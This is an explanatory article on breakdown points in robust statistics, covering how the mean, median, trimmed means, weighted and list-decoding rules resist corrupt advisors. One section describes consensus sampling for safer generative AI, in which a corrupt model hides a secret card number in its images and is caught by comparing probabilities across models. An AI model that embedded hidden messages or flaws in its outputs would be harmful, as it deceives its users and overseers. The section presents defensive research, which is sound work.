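# Breakdown Points: How Many Corrupt Advisors a Robust Aggregator Can Withstand

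## What is a breakdown point, and what does it say about corrupt advisors?

The breakdown point of a rule that combines several inputs into one output is the smallest fraction of the inputs that someone would have to replace to push the output arbitrarily far. The measure comes from robust statistics, the study of methods that keep working when some of the data is wrong. Statisticians devised it for blunders such as misplaced decimal points and copying errors, but it also covers deliberate deception because it is defined by the worst possible replacements.

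Suppose a decision-maker asks n advisors, which may be people, instruments or computer programs, for a number. Most report honestly, and their answers differ because each makes ordinary errors. But f of them are corrupt. They may report anything, may know the combining rule and everyone else's report, and may collude with each other. The decision-maker may have some idea of how large f could be but does not know which advisors are corrupt. Computer scientists call such advisors Byzantine. In a Byzantine fault, a component keeps sending messages, but their content may be anything. This is harder to deal with than a crash, because a crashed component stops sending messages and others can detect that.

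An aggregator is a rule that combines the n reports into one number. For example, 11 advisors might honestly forecast a company's profit for next year, in millions of dollars, as 40, 44, 46, 47, 49, 50, 51, 53, 54, 56 and 60. The mean is the sum divided by the number of reports, 550/11 = 50. The median is the middle report when they are sorted, here the sixth, which is also 50. (With an even number of reports, the median is usually the average of the middle two.) A trimmed mean drops the k largest and the k smallest reports and averages the rest. With k = 2, it drops 40, 44, 56 and 60, and the remaining seven average 50. All three rules therefore give 50 for this panel when everyone is honest.

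Variance measures scatter as the average squared distance from the mean, which for these 11 forecasts is 324/11, or about 29.5. An aggregator's output also has a variance, because a different panel of equally honest advisors would have produced somewhat different reports. Bias is a shift in one direction that does not average out from panel to panel. Independent honest errors mostly produce variance in the output, which shrinks as the panel grows. Corrupt advisors who all push the same way produce bias, which a larger panel does not reduce if the corrupt share stays the same.

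### What one, five and six corrupt advisors can do

If the advisor who would have said 40 says 1000 instead, the reports sum to 1510 and the mean jumps to about 137, more than twice the highest honest forecast. A single corrupt advisor among the 11 who knows the other reports can also set the mean to any value t. The other ten reports add up to 510, so a report of 11t − 510 makes the mean exactly t. To get a mean of 70, the advisor reports 260, and to get a mean of zero, the advisor reports a loss of 510.

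The median hardly moves. The false 1000 goes last in the order, every honest report above 40 moves one place earlier, and the sixth value, the median, is now 51. The table shows the attack continuing, with the lowest remaining honest forecast replaced by 1000 at each step.

| Forecasts replaced by 1000 | Mean | Trimmed mean (k = 2) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 137 | 51.4 | 51 |
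| 2 | 224 | 53.3 | 53 |
| 3 | 311 | 189 | 54 |
| 4 | 398 | 325 | 56 |
| 5 | 484 | 460 | 60 |
| 6 | 570 | 596 | 1000 |

With five false reports, the median is 60, which is still an honest report, because the six remaining honest reports fill the first six places and the largest of them is in the middle. The median would be the same if each of the five false reports had been a billion. A sixth replacement puts a false report in the middle place, so the six corrupt advisors can make the median any value they agree on. The trimmed mean breaks down at the third replacement because it discards only two reports from the top, so the third false one enters the average.

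### The definition and its two conventions

Let T(x) be the aggregator's output on the honest list x, and let x′ be any list made by replacing m of the n entries with arbitrary values. The aggregator breaks down at m if T(x′) can be arbitrarily far from T(x). The breakdown point is the smallest such m, divided by n. Davies and Gather (2007) state this definition in *The Breakdown Point* and give the median's breakdown point as ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, which is 6/11 for the panel of 11. The mean's is 1/11, and that of a trimmed mean that drops k reports at each end is (k + 1)/n, or 3/11 for k = 2.

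The MIT lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) instead define the breakdown point as the largest number of replacements that the rule withstands, divided by n. Under this definition, the median of 11 values has a breakdown point of 5/11 and the mean has 0. Loh's lecture slides, *Robust statistics* (2023), follow the same convention. One textbook may therefore give 6/11 and another 5/11 for the same rule on the same panel, and both be correct. The difference is negligible in a sample of thousands, but for the median of five advisors the two figures are 3/5 and 2/5. A reader who takes 3/5 as the fraction the median withstands will trust the panel with one corrupt member too many. The 6/11 figure is above the well-known 50% ceiling only because six is the first whole number above half of 11.

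The lecture notes also cover rules that pick a report by its rank. For example, a cautious decision-maker might prefer the third-lowest forecast to the middle one. A rule that takes the j-th smallest of n reports withstands j − 1 or n − j corrupt ones, whichever is less, because attackers can submit either very low or very high reports. The third-lowest of 11 therefore withstands two. The minimum and the maximum withstand none, and no rank withstands more than the median.

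Some definitions add false inputs to the honest ones instead of replacing any. With eleven honest forecasts, the median stays within their range when ten false ones are added, but it can break down when an eleventh is added, at 11 false forecasts out of 22. Replacement fits a panel of fixed size better, because a corrupt advisor takes a seat that an honest one might have had.

The breakdown point of the mean or the median does not depend on the honest reports, but for some statistics it does. One example is the median absolute deviation, the median of the reports' distances from their own median, which is a common robust measure of how much advisors disagree. Davies and Gather give a sample of 11 values in which exactly five are 1.3. Changing another value from 1.0 to 1.3 makes six values identical, and the measure falls from 0.2 to zero, which conventionally counts as breakdown for a measure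 of spread. One corrupt advisor on such a panel could make it appear unanimous. In a sample of 11 distinct values, the measure breaks down only at the fifth replacement.

### Where the idea came from

Frank Hampel introduced the term "breakdown point" in his 1968 doctoral thesis at Berkeley. Hampel (2005) recounts in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* that a 1967 paper by J. L. Hodges inspired it. Hodges had written about a narrower notion, an estimate's "tolerance of extreme values".

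In his thesis, Hampel used a linear approximation to describe how a very small amount of contamination affects an estimate. The approximation holds only up to some amount of contamination, and he needed the breakdown point, where the error becomes infinite, as the simplest indication of that limit. He later offered a rule of thumb that the approximation is very accurate up to about a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it. Hampel published the definition in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971).

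That definition dealt with probability distributions and very large samples, and Hampel saw no need for a general one that counted individual data points. David Donoho (1982) and then Donoho and Peter Huber (1983) supplied one, the version with m replacements out of n. It suits a panel of 11 advisors much better than a definition based on limits.

None of this work assumed malice. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, collected reports of how often gross errors occur in practice, including a rate of 8–12% in a spot check of a clinic's medical data, and concluded that 5–10% wrong values were the rule rather than the exception. The same survey called the breakdown point "a weak and simple, but important global measure of robustness". It applies to deliberate lies as well as accidental errors because its definition covers every possible replacement, however the wrong values arise. Loh's slides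 describe it as a very rough notion that has nothing to do with the distribution of the data. That is an advantage when dealing with corrupt advisors, since nobody has a probability distribution for what a colluding group will say.

### What the number leaves out

Breakdown means unbounded error, but a bounded error can still be ruinous. Suppose the most optimistic of the 11 advisors had honestly said 400 instead of 60. The honest median is still 50. If five corrupt advisors replace the five lowest forecasts with 1000, the median moves to 400. The rule has not broken down, because no larger lie could move the median past 400, but a decision-maker would be acting on a forecast eight times the honest median. The maximum bias, a separate quantity from the breakdown point, is the largest shift that a given number of corrupt advisors can cause, and it depends on how widely the honest reports spread.

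Replacing infinity with a finite tolerance in the definition would make the breakdown point depend on the panel as well as the rule. With a tolerance of 5, the median of the original panel would fail at the fourth false report, when it reaches 56. It would fail later on a panel that agreed more closely and sooner on a more divided one. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, defend the infinite version for its simplicity. They compare it to a derivative, which is defined by a limit but still describes how a function behaves over small finite steps. The comparison seems fair for the mean and the median. In the table above, the mean goes badly wrong at the first false report, while the median stays among the honest values until the sixth.

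A rule can also satisfy the letter of the definition without being any safer. He (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, takes an arbitrary rule and limits its output to the range from −n to n, where n is the number of reports. The output can never become infinite, so the rule never breaks down, but with the panel of 11 it would return 11 when every advisor is honest and the forecasts centre on 50. He (2005) advises keeping to the spirit of the concept. A less contrived example is a question whose answers have natural limits. If the 11 reports were percentages, the mean would always stay between 0 and 100 and would formally have a breakdown point of 1, yet five advisors could raise it from 50 to about 75 by replacing the lowest five reports with 100. The median would go to 60, as before. Comparisons of breakdown points are therefore informative mainly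 among rules with translation equivariance, meaning that if every advisor adds the same constant, the output rises by that constant. The proof of the 50% ceiling depends on this property, which the cut-off rule lacks.

The breakdown point assumes the most damaging arrangement of bad data, so it understates how many merely careless advisors a rule can withstand. Tyler (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, shows how the common reading of it, as the proportion of bad data a rule can tolerate, can mislead. The example is a rule that looks for the place where the reports lie most densely. In Tyler's simulated data, 80% of the values scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and 20% form a tight cluster around 5. If the rule looks for density on a fine enough scale, it settles on the cluster and follows it however far away it moves. Yet rules of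 this type withstand a majority of bad values when those values are more widely scattered than the good ones. A fifth of the advisors can therefore control such a rule by coordinating their reports, even though a much larger number making independent errors cannot.

The importance of the breakdown point depends on which kind of error the decision-maker expects. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, thought the 1983 paper with Donoho had helped to give methods with high breakdown points an exaggerated importance in regression, the fitting of lines and curves to data. Huber judged uncritical insistence on a breakdown point close to 50% to be just as foolish as uncritical use of a procedure that breaks down below 5%. Huber was writing about data analysis, where gross errors are seldom coordinated. There is a stronger reason to want the highest breakdown point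 available when an opponent can choose how many advisors to corrupt.

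## Can any rule survive when half of the advisors are corrupt?

Suppose ten advisors estimate the same quantity, and five report 0 while five report 100. The truth could be 0, with the second five colluding, or 100, with the first five colluding. A rule that uses only the reports must give the same output in both cases, because the reports are identical. An output of 50 is off by 50 in both cases, and any other output is off by more than 50 in one of them. If the second five had reported a million instead of 100, the unavoidable error would have been half a million. Choosing the output at random does not help, because the average errors in the two cases still add up to at least 100.

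Honest reports normally scatter, but corrupt advisors can copy that scatter. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) describes a dataset whose false half has the same distribution as the real half apart from a large shift, so it is impossible to tell from the data alone which half is real.

If at most four of the ten can be corrupt, the deadlock disappears. The honest group then has at least six members, and any two groups of six in a panel of ten share at least two members, so they cannot give entirely different answers. With n advisors and f corrupt ones, the guaranteed overlap is n − 2f. The same number limits accuracy near the breakdown point. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (Peng and Neykov, 2026) shows that, for normally distributed reports, the worst-case error is at least about as large as it would be with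 n − 2f honest reports and no corruption. In the worst case, then, a panel of 1000 with 450 corrupt members is no more accurate than about 100 honest advisors, and with 499 corrupt members it is no more accurate than about two. Another part of the error does not shrink as the panel grows, but it increases only logarithmically as the corrupt share approaches one half. These results assume that the honest advisors are aiming at the same answer. If they legitimately disagree, the limit can be lower than half.

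### The proof from translation equivariance

The argument about 0 and 100 measures error against the truth, but breakdown is a shift away from the honest output. The 50% ceiling therefore needs a separate proof, which relies on translation equivariance. Oja (2005), in another *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, gives a short version of this proof for an even number of advisors.

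Let x₁, …, x₁₀ be the honest reports, T the rule, and c any positive number, say 1000. Make one corrupted list by adding c to the first five reports, and another by subtracting c from the last five:

A = (x₁ + c, …, x₅ + c, x₆, …, x₁₀)

B = (x₁, …, x₅, x₆ − c, …, x₁₀ − c)

Adding c to every entry of B gives A, so equivariance requires T(A) = T(B) + c. The two outputs are 1000 apart, so at least one of them is 500 or more from the honest output T(x), even though each list contains only five false reports. The attackers can make c as large as they like, so five corrupt advisors out of ten can break any translation-equivariant rule.

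For an odd panel, Davies and Gather use the same shift with unequal groups. With 11 advisors, the attackers add c to six of the reports. Subtracting c from every report in that list restores those six and displaces the other five, so the first list has six false reports and the second has five. Six corrupt advisors are therefore always enough to break the aggregator. The argument does not work with five, because one of the two lists must contain at least six false reports. In general, it gives a ceiling of ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, where the numerator is half of n, rounded up.

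The median's breakdown point is exactly this fraction, so no translation-equivariant rule, however elaborate, can do better.

To defeat every equivariant rule, the attackers have to imitate the honest advisors closely. If three honest advisors report 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8, and three corrupt ones report the same numbers plus a constant, any equivariant rule breaks down as the constant grows. But the copy is imperfect if one corrupt advisor reports 1.51 plus the constant instead of 1.5 plus the constant. Davies and Gather point out that it is easy to define an equivariant rule that survives this attack, although the median does not. One such rule would select the cluster whose middle report is closer to its lowest.

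Hampel guessed that a rule of this kind would have a breakdown point of only 0.005 if small errors in the reports also count. Moving 1.5 and 1.51 each by 0.005 towards the other does make the clusters identical again. Davies and Gather also give a more realistic example, in which 1% of the data points lie very close to a straight line and the other 99% are noise. An equivariant method may well find the line. A rule can thus survive a corrupt majority that doesn't try to look honest, but colluders who know the honest reports have a strong incentive to copy them.

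The theorem behind the proof also covers measures of disagreement, which should double when all the gaps between reports double. Their maximum breakdown point can be lower. In the sample of 11 reports that includes five of 1.3, stretching the data around 1.3 leaves those five unchanged. Attackers need to displace only half of the other six, so no such measure can have a breakdown point above 3/11 for this sample. If all 11 reports were distinct, the limit would be 5/11.

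### Rules that do not follow the reports

A rule that always outputs 7 never breaks down, because corrupt reports cannot move it even if all the advisors are corrupt. The proof does not cover this rule, which is not translation equivariant because its output stays at 7 when every advisor adds 1000. The argument about 0 and 100 still applies, since it covers every rule. The constant rule also ignores honest advisors, so if the truth is a million, it is off by nearly a million even when the whole panel is honest.

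Some statisticians have tried to change the definition so that the constant rule counts as broken. Oja, who calls the rule "stupid", considers a version in which a rule also breaks down when its output is driven to the edge of its possible values. The constant rule has only one possible value, so it is broken from the start. Genton and Lucas (2005), in their discussion of the same paper, propose that a rule breaks down once its output carries no information about the honest data.

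Davies and Gather (2005), in *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, object that a small technical change defeats this proposal. The rule from the previous section cuts its output off at −n and n. Adding 1/n times the average of the sines of the reports to that output makes it always vary a little with the honest data. The rule then never breaks down under the new definition, yet it is no more useful than before. They also argue that a fixed answer can be acceptable, giving the example of an insurer legally required to use 75 years as the life expectancy of every man. The insurer would notice the effect, but it would not be the "ruinous downfall" that the word breakdown suggests. A prescribed value of 65 would be ruinous, because it is much further from how long men actually live. Their objection seems right for a decision-maker, who is harmed by the distance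 between the output and the truth rather than by a lack of information.

Giving up equivariance makes more sense when the decision-maker knows the range of possible answers in advance, as with the percentages in the previous section. The known range then provides the protection, which fails if the truth lies outside that range.

The other ways past the ceiling keep the rule responsive. They change how many answers the rule returns, what the decision-maker knows beyond the reports, how much weight each advisor gets, or whether the rule must return an answer at all.

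### A short list instead of one answer

In the opening example, the list "0 or 100" is certain to contain a good answer. Charikar and colleagues study this idea under the name list-decodable learning, which Balcan and colleagues introduced in 2008. The rule returns several candidates and guarantees that at least one of them is accurate. The list contains roughly 1/α candidates, where α is the honest fraction of the panel.

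A simple procedure for single numbers shows why. Suppose that 20 of 100 advisors are honest, so α = 0.2, and that the decision-maker knows the honest reports lie within 10 of each other. The decision-maker finds an interval of width 10 that contains at least 20 reports, adds its midpoint to a list, removes those reports, and repeats until no such interval is left. Each round removes at least 20 reports, so the list has at most five entries. The procedure cannot stop while all 20 honest reports remain, because they fit in one such interval, so some round must remove an honest report. The midpoint from that round is within 5 of that report and therefore within 15 of every honest report.

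No method can guarantee a shorter list, because the 100 reports might form five groups of 20, centred on 0, 100, 200, 300 and 400, and any group might be the honest one. *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) uses this construction to show that the smallest possible list is of order 1/α.

The method of Charikar and colleagues requires only a limit on the variance of the honest reports, not a known interval that contains them all, and it also works when each report consists of many numbers. They explain that it succeeds because false data that resembles the honest data can bias the answer only slightly, while false data that differs greatly forms a separate cluster, which gets its own entry on the list of possible answers.

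Their bound on the list length is ⌊1/((1 − ε)α)⌋, for any ε the decision-maker chooses up to one half. With a fifth of the panel honest (α = 0.2), ε = 0.1 gives at most five candidates and ε = 0.5 gives at most ten. The error bound is proportional to 1/√ε, so it is about 2.2 times smaller for the longer list. For estimating a mean, the error is at most of order σ√(log(2/α)/α), where σ is the standard deviation of the honest reports. The error therefore grows as honest advisors become rarer, and adding more advisors in the same proportions does not eliminate it. If at least 51% of the data is honest, a single answer is enough.

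More accuracy requires a much longer list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) proves that for normally distributed honest reports, an error of r standard deviations requires a list whose length is the exponential of a constant times log²(1/α)/r². Halving the error quadruples the exponent. If the constant were 1 and a quarter of the panel were honest (α = 1/4), the list would need about 7 candidates for an error of one standard deviation, about 2,200 for half a standard deviation, and a number with 84 digits for a tenth. Lists are thus practical for separating very different answers but not for estimating one precisely. The decision-maker must also choose from the list, and the reports cannot determine which candidate is right.

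### A few trusted reports

One report that the decision-maker knows to be honest can settle that choice. In the opening example, if a trusted eleventh advisor says 3, the answer is 0 rather than 100. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model, in which a large untrusted dataset comes with a small, carefully checked sample. The number of trusted reports needed to choose among m candidates grows only as log m, so even a long list of candidates requires few reports.

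The conversion also works in reverse. If a method needs k trusted reports and none are available, the decision-maker can draw k untrusted reports at random and treat them as trusted. All k are honest with probability about αᵏ, so among about (1/α)ᵏ such draws, at least one draw is likely to be entirely honest. Running the method on every draw produces a list of that length. With a fifth of the panel honest and k = 3, the list has about 125 candidates.

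How much the untrusted reports help depends on how many numbers each report contains. Chen and colleagues combine their list of length L with about log(L)/r² trusted reports to get a single answer with an error of at most r standard deviations. If each report is one number, this is no improvement, because averaging about 1/r² trusted reports is just as accurate. If each report has d entries, however, averaging takes about d/r² trusted reports, while the number their method needs does not depend on d. The saving can be large when d is in the thousands, but the method then needs an enormous number of untrusted reports.

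The decision-maker also has to choose an honest advisor to trust. If the trusted advisor is corrupt, they could pick the worst candidate on the list, but not an answer outside it.

### Unequal weights

The proof still applies if a decision-maker gives more weight to advisors they think are more reliable, because it does not depend on the rule treating all advisors alike. For any division of a panel into two groups, raising the first group's reports by c gives one list, and lowering the second group's reports by c instead gives another. These lists again differ by c in every entry. So at least one of the two groups can break the rule if all its members are corrupt, and weights can only change which one.

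A weighted median, for example, counts each report as many times as its weight and then takes the middle value. If one of ten advisors has a weight of 6 and the others have a weight of 1 each, the total is 15, and the output stays within the range of the honest reports as long as the corrupt weight is at most 7. The rule therefore withstands seven corrupt advisors if the heavily weighted one is honest. But that advisor and any two others have a combined weight of 8 and can set the output to anything. The breakdown point, which assumes the worst choice of corrupt advisors, therefore falls from 5/10 with equal weights to 3/10.

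The ceiling of one half thus still applies to the corrupt share of the total weight. Weighting helps if honest advisors get more weight, but it hurts if attackers can choose whom to corrupt, because they will start with the advisors who have the most weight. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2025) studies networks of computers that exchange values with their neighbours, and measures the threat to each honest computer by the total weight of its corrupt neighbours.

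### Permission to abstain

A rule that may decline to answer can be safe against a corrupt majority. Suppose up to seven of ten advisors are corrupt, and the decision-maker answers only if at least eight reports lie within one unit of each other, using the midpoint of those reports. Any eight advisors include an honest one, so the answer is within half a unit of an honest report. Seven corrupt advisors can still prevent any answer by scattering their reports.

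In general, this rule requires agreement among f + 1 advisors, which the n − f honest ones can supply on their own only if f is less than n/2. Allowing the rule to abstain therefore keeps it safe for any f, but it can't guarantee an answer once half of the advisors are corrupt.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) finds the same division for advisors that are AI models. A generative model assigns a probability to every possible text or image and draws its output from those probabilities. The output can be dangerous in ways that provably no inspection of it can detect, such as a picture that hides a secret message or a long program that hides a security flaw. Comparing the models' probabilities can still reveal the problem, because a corrupt model is much more likely than the honest models to produce its doctored output.

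Their algorithm assumes that at least s of the n models are safe, but it doesn't need to know which. It picks a model at random, draws a candidate output from it, and looks up the probability that each of the n models assigns to that candidate. It accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these values divided by the average of all n. If it rejects the candidate, it tries again, and after R failed rounds it abstains. With three models and s = 2, suppose the two safe models assign a candidate probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.0002 and a corrupt one assigns it 0.9. The algorithm divides 0.00015 by about 0.3, so it accepts the candidate with a probability of about 1 in 2,000. If all three models assign similar probabilities, it nearly always accepts.

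Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average probability for the s safest models. This holds for any s, even s = 1, and for any definition of unsafe. But they guarantee an answer only if most of the models are safe. If only s of the n models are safe and s is at most n/2, at least s are corrupt, and they can assign zero probability to everything the safe models would produce. The s smallest values are then all zero, so the algorithm always rejects.

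The models in a safe majority must also overlap, meaning that they assign substantial probability to the same outputs. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the probability that the algorithm abstains is at most 0.9 to the power R, where R is the number of rounds. With 20 rounds, that limit is about 12%, but the algorithm's risk can be up to 20 times that of the safe models. That increase is tolerable if the safe models fail once in a million times, but not if they fail once in a hundred.

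Kalai and colleagues tested the method on images for 30 prompts, with two honest sources and one that hid a 20-digit card number in every picture. Picking a source at random would return a doctored image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no doctored images, but it abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. The test was easy because the two honest sources were the same image model, so their overlap was complete, and the corrupt source put all its probability on its own output. With only 30 prompts, the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 12%.

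Separately trained language models may overlap very little on long texts, since the same content can be phrased in so many ways. Consensus sampling is better suited to yes-or-no decisions and short factual answers. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that frequent abstention makes the method less useful, and proposes a version that never abstains and instead uses the record of rejected samples to identify unsafe models. Such a version cannot offer the same protection when half of the models are corrupt. If two models have no outputs in common and either might be the safe one, a rule that always answers will be wrong at least half of the time in one of the two cases.

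### Without a trusted centre

Every argument so far assumes a trusted decision-maker who collects one report from each advisor. When participants exchange reports directly, a corrupt one can tell different recipients different things, and the ceiling can fall to one third. Suppose that A and B are honest and hold the values 0 and 100, and that C is corrupt and reports 0 to A and 100 to B. The median of the three values is then 0 for A and 100 for B, so neither has moved closer to their average of 50. A central collector would have received one report from C and computed one median. A and B cannot solve the problem by comparing what C told them, because if A tells B that C said 0 and C denies it, B cannot know which of them is lying. Gaucher and colleagues prove that in a fully connected network with equal weights, no method can guarantee to bring the honest participants closer to their average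 unless they outnumber the corrupt ones by more than two to one. This matches the limit that Lamport and colleagues established in 1982 for the Byzantine generals problem, in which the honest participants must agree on a common decision. In sparser networks, the limit depends on how well the honest participants are connected to each other. The practical rule that Gaucher and colleagues propose has a weaker guarantee, which covers corrupt shares of up to about one fifth in a fully connected network.

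## What do the median and the trimmed mean cost in accuracy?

A rule that resists corrupt advisors loses accuracy in two ways. When every advisor is honest, the rule wastes some of the information in their reports, so its output varies more from panel to panel than the mean does. When a minority small enough for the rule to tolerate is corrupt, the output still shifts, but only by a bounded amount. Heavier trimming generally wastes more information but limits the shift more.

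### When every advisor is honest

A rule's efficiency is the variance of the best rule divided by its own variance, both measured on honest data. A rule with 64% efficiency needs 100 advisors to be as accurate as the best rule is with 64. If honest reports follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best rule is the mean. Its variance is σ²/n, where n is the number of advisors and σ is the standard deviation of their reports.

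The median does worse because it uses little more than the order of the reports. Suppose the truth is 0 and σ is 1. The share of reports below 0 varies from panel to panel around one half, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). The bell curve has a height of 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, at its centre, so about 0.4d of the reports lie within a small distance d on one side of it. An error in the share therefore produces an error about 2.5 times as large in the median, giving the median a standard deviation of about 1.25/√n, compared with 1/√n for the mean. The mean's variance is 2/π, or about 64%, of the median's in large panels, and about 70% with five advisors. For the 11 profit forecasts, where σ is about 5.4, the mean has a standard deviation of about 1.6 and the median about 2.

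Trimmed means lie between these extremes. A trimmed mean that drops the k lowest and k highest reports withstands k corrupt advisors, because every remaining report lies within the range of the honest ones. With k = 5 in a panel of 11, only the middle report is left, so the trimmed mean equals the median.

In large panels of normal reports with σ = 1, the variance of a trimmed mean is V/n, where

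V = [∫ x²φ(x) dx + 2αz²] / (1 − 2α)²

Here α is the share trimmed from each end, φ is the bell curve, z is the point with a share α of the area under the curve to its right, and the integral runs from −z to z. For α = 0.1, z is 1.28 and the bracket is 0.350 + 0.328. V is therefore 0.679/0.64 = 1.06, and the efficiency is 1/1.06, or 94%. This rule discards a fifth of the reports but lowers efficiency by only 6%, because the discarded reports still help determine which ones are in the middle. The same formula gives the efficiencies of the other trimmed means in the table.

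| Share trimmed from each end | Corrupt advisors withstood in a panel of 100 | Efficiency on normal reports |
|---|---|---|
| None (the mean) | 0 | 100% |
| 5% | 5 | 97% |
| 10% | 10 | 94% |
| 20% | 20 | 87% |
| 25% | 25 | 84% |
| 30% | 30 | 80% |
| 40% | 40 | 72% |
| Full (the median) | 49 | 64% |

The Hodges–Lehmann estimator offers more protection than a light trim and loses almost no efficiency. It averages every pair of reports, including each report paired with itself, and takes the median of those averages, of which a panel of 11 has 66. Hodges and Lehmann proved in 1963 that the efficiency of such an estimator relative to the mean equals the efficiency of the rank test it is based on relative to the standard t-test. For normally distributed reports, that is 3/π, or about 95.5%. An average is safe only if both of its reports are honest, so when a share e of the reports is corrupt,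 a fraction (1 − e)² of the averages is safe. The estimator breaks down when that fraction falls to one half, which happens when e is 1 − 1/√2, or about 29%.

All these figures assume normally distributed reports, which favors the mean. Under other conditions, robust rules can be more accurate than the mean even when no advisor is corrupt. Hampel's 1973 survey describes a calculation by the statistician John Tukey in which up to 10% of the reports have three times the usual standard deviation, as they might if some advisors were mildly careless but honest. At 10%, the mean's efficiency falls to about 70% and the median does better. A trimmed mean that drops 6% from each end keeps an efficiency above about 95% over the whole range. The survey also cites evidence that even careful measurements have somewhat more extreme errors than a normal distribution predicts, enough to put the mean's efficiency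 between 80% and 93%.

Hampel analyzes a 1905 dataset comparing how much two drugs lengthened the sleep of ten patients. Nine of the ten differences are between 0 and 2.4 hours, and the other is 4.6. The mean of all ten is 1.58, the 20% trimmed mean is 1.33 and the median is 1.30. The 95% confidence interval, a range meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, runs from 0.70 to 2.46 for the mean but only from 0.87 to 1.79 for the trimmed mean. The median's interval, from 0.8 to 2.4, is almost as wide as the mean's.

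Lopsided honest reports create a different problem. Hampel gives the example of incomes, where a few very large values legitimately raise the average. If a decision-maker wants the average, the median estimates the wrong quantity, and a larger panel does not correct the error. The same error could occur when a minority of honest advisors foresee a disaster that the others have missed. The comparisons below assume that honest reports scatter symmetrically around the truth.

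### When a tolerated minority is corrupt

Suppose three corrupt advisors replace the three lowest of the 11 profit forecasts with 1000, as in the table in the first section. The mean rises from 50 to about 311, the trimmed mean with k = 2 rises to about 189, and the median rises only to 54. With k = 3, the trimmed mean excludes all three false reports along with the honest 47, 49 and 50, and averages 51, 53, 54, 56 and 60 to get 54.8. The Hodges–Lehmann estimator rises from 50 to 56.75.

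The rules that withstand the attack still move upwards by 4 to 7. They remove the false reports or limit their influence, but they cannot restore the low forecasts that the attackers replaced. The trimmed mean also removes another three honest reports from the low end, because it trims both ends regardless of which one is under attack.

Loh's slides derive the median's maximum bias, the largest shift that a given corrupt share can cause, for a large panel. The derivation uses a mixture model in which a fraction 1 − e of the reports follow the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the remaining fraction e can be anything. The corrupt advisors do most harm by all reporting values on the same side, far from the truth. If they all report high values, every report below the median is honest. The median b then satisfies

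(1 − e)Φ(b) = 1/2

where Φ(b) is the share of a standard normal distribution below b. The maximum bias is therefore the normal quantile at 1/(2(1 − e)), meaning the value with that share of the distribution below it. For example, if 20 of 100 advisors report enormous numbers, the 50 lowest reports all come from the 80 honest advisors. The median lies at the point that separates the lowest 50 of those 80 from the rest, which is the 62.5th percentile of the honest reports, or 0.32 standard deviations above the truth.

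This model assumes that the corrupt advisors are a fixed group whose honest opinions would have been typical of the panel. Attackers who see all the reports before choosing which to replace can do more damage by replacing the lowest ones, as in the profit example. The median then moves to the 1/2 + e quantile of the honest reports. The table gives both shifts in standard deviations of the honest reports.

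| Corrupt share | Maximum bias of the median | If attackers replace the lowest reports |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| 45% | 1.34 | 1.64 |

The profit example fits the last column well despite its small panel. With 3 of 11 forecasts replaced, the formula predicts a shift of 0.75 standard deviations, and the actual shift was 4, or 0.74 standard deviations.

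For a small corrupt share e, the maximum bias is about 1.25e. At a corrupt share of 12.5%, a quarter of the breakdown point, this linear approximation gives 0.157, while the true value is 0.180. Hampel's rule of thumb that linear approximations are very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point is therefore slightly too optimistic here.

### Why more advisors do not help

The maximum bias depends on the fraction of advisors who are corrupt, not on the size of the panel. If a panel grows while a fifth of its members remain corrupt, the random error shrinks but the maximum bias stays the same. The median's random error is about 1.25/√n and its maximum bias is about 1.25e, so the bias exceeds the random error when more than roughly √n advisors are corrupt. That threshold is 10 advisors (10%) in a panel of 100, but only 100 (1%) in a panel of 10,000.

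A simulation in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location* (Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar, 2001) shows how misleading the extra precision can be. It drew 10,000 samples of normal data for each setting, placed a fixed share of false values four standard deviations above the truth, and computed the usual 95% confidence intervals around a robust estimate. With 10% false values, the intervals contained the truth 91% of the time for samples of 20, 67% for samples of 100 and 39% for samples of 200. With 20% false values and samples of 200, they almost never did. The intervals narrowed as the samples grew, as they should for honest data, but they stayed centred on the wrong value. A decision-maker who judges a panel's reliability by how closely its members agree could likewise trust a wrong estimate.

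### Why the median is best against the worst shift

According to Fraiman and colleagues, Peter Huber proved in a 1964 paper that no translation-equivariant rule has a smaller maximum bias than the median in this model. Loh's slides sketch the proof, which resembles the one for the 50% ceiling.

When 20% of the advisors are corrupt, the median's maximum bias is 0.32. The honest reports, which are 80% of the total, form a bell curve around 0. The corrupt advisors can make the combined curve symmetric around 0.32 by adding reports to the right of 0.32 until that side mirrors the left. This is possible because the mirror image is never below the honest curve on that side, and filling the gap takes exactly 20% of all reports. They could instead make the combined curve symmetric around −0.32 by adding reports to the left of −0.32 in the same way.

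The second set of reports is the first shifted by 0.64, so any translation-equivariant rule gives outputs 0.64 apart. The truth is 0 in both cases, so at least one output is off by 0.32 or more. The median is never off by more than 0.32.

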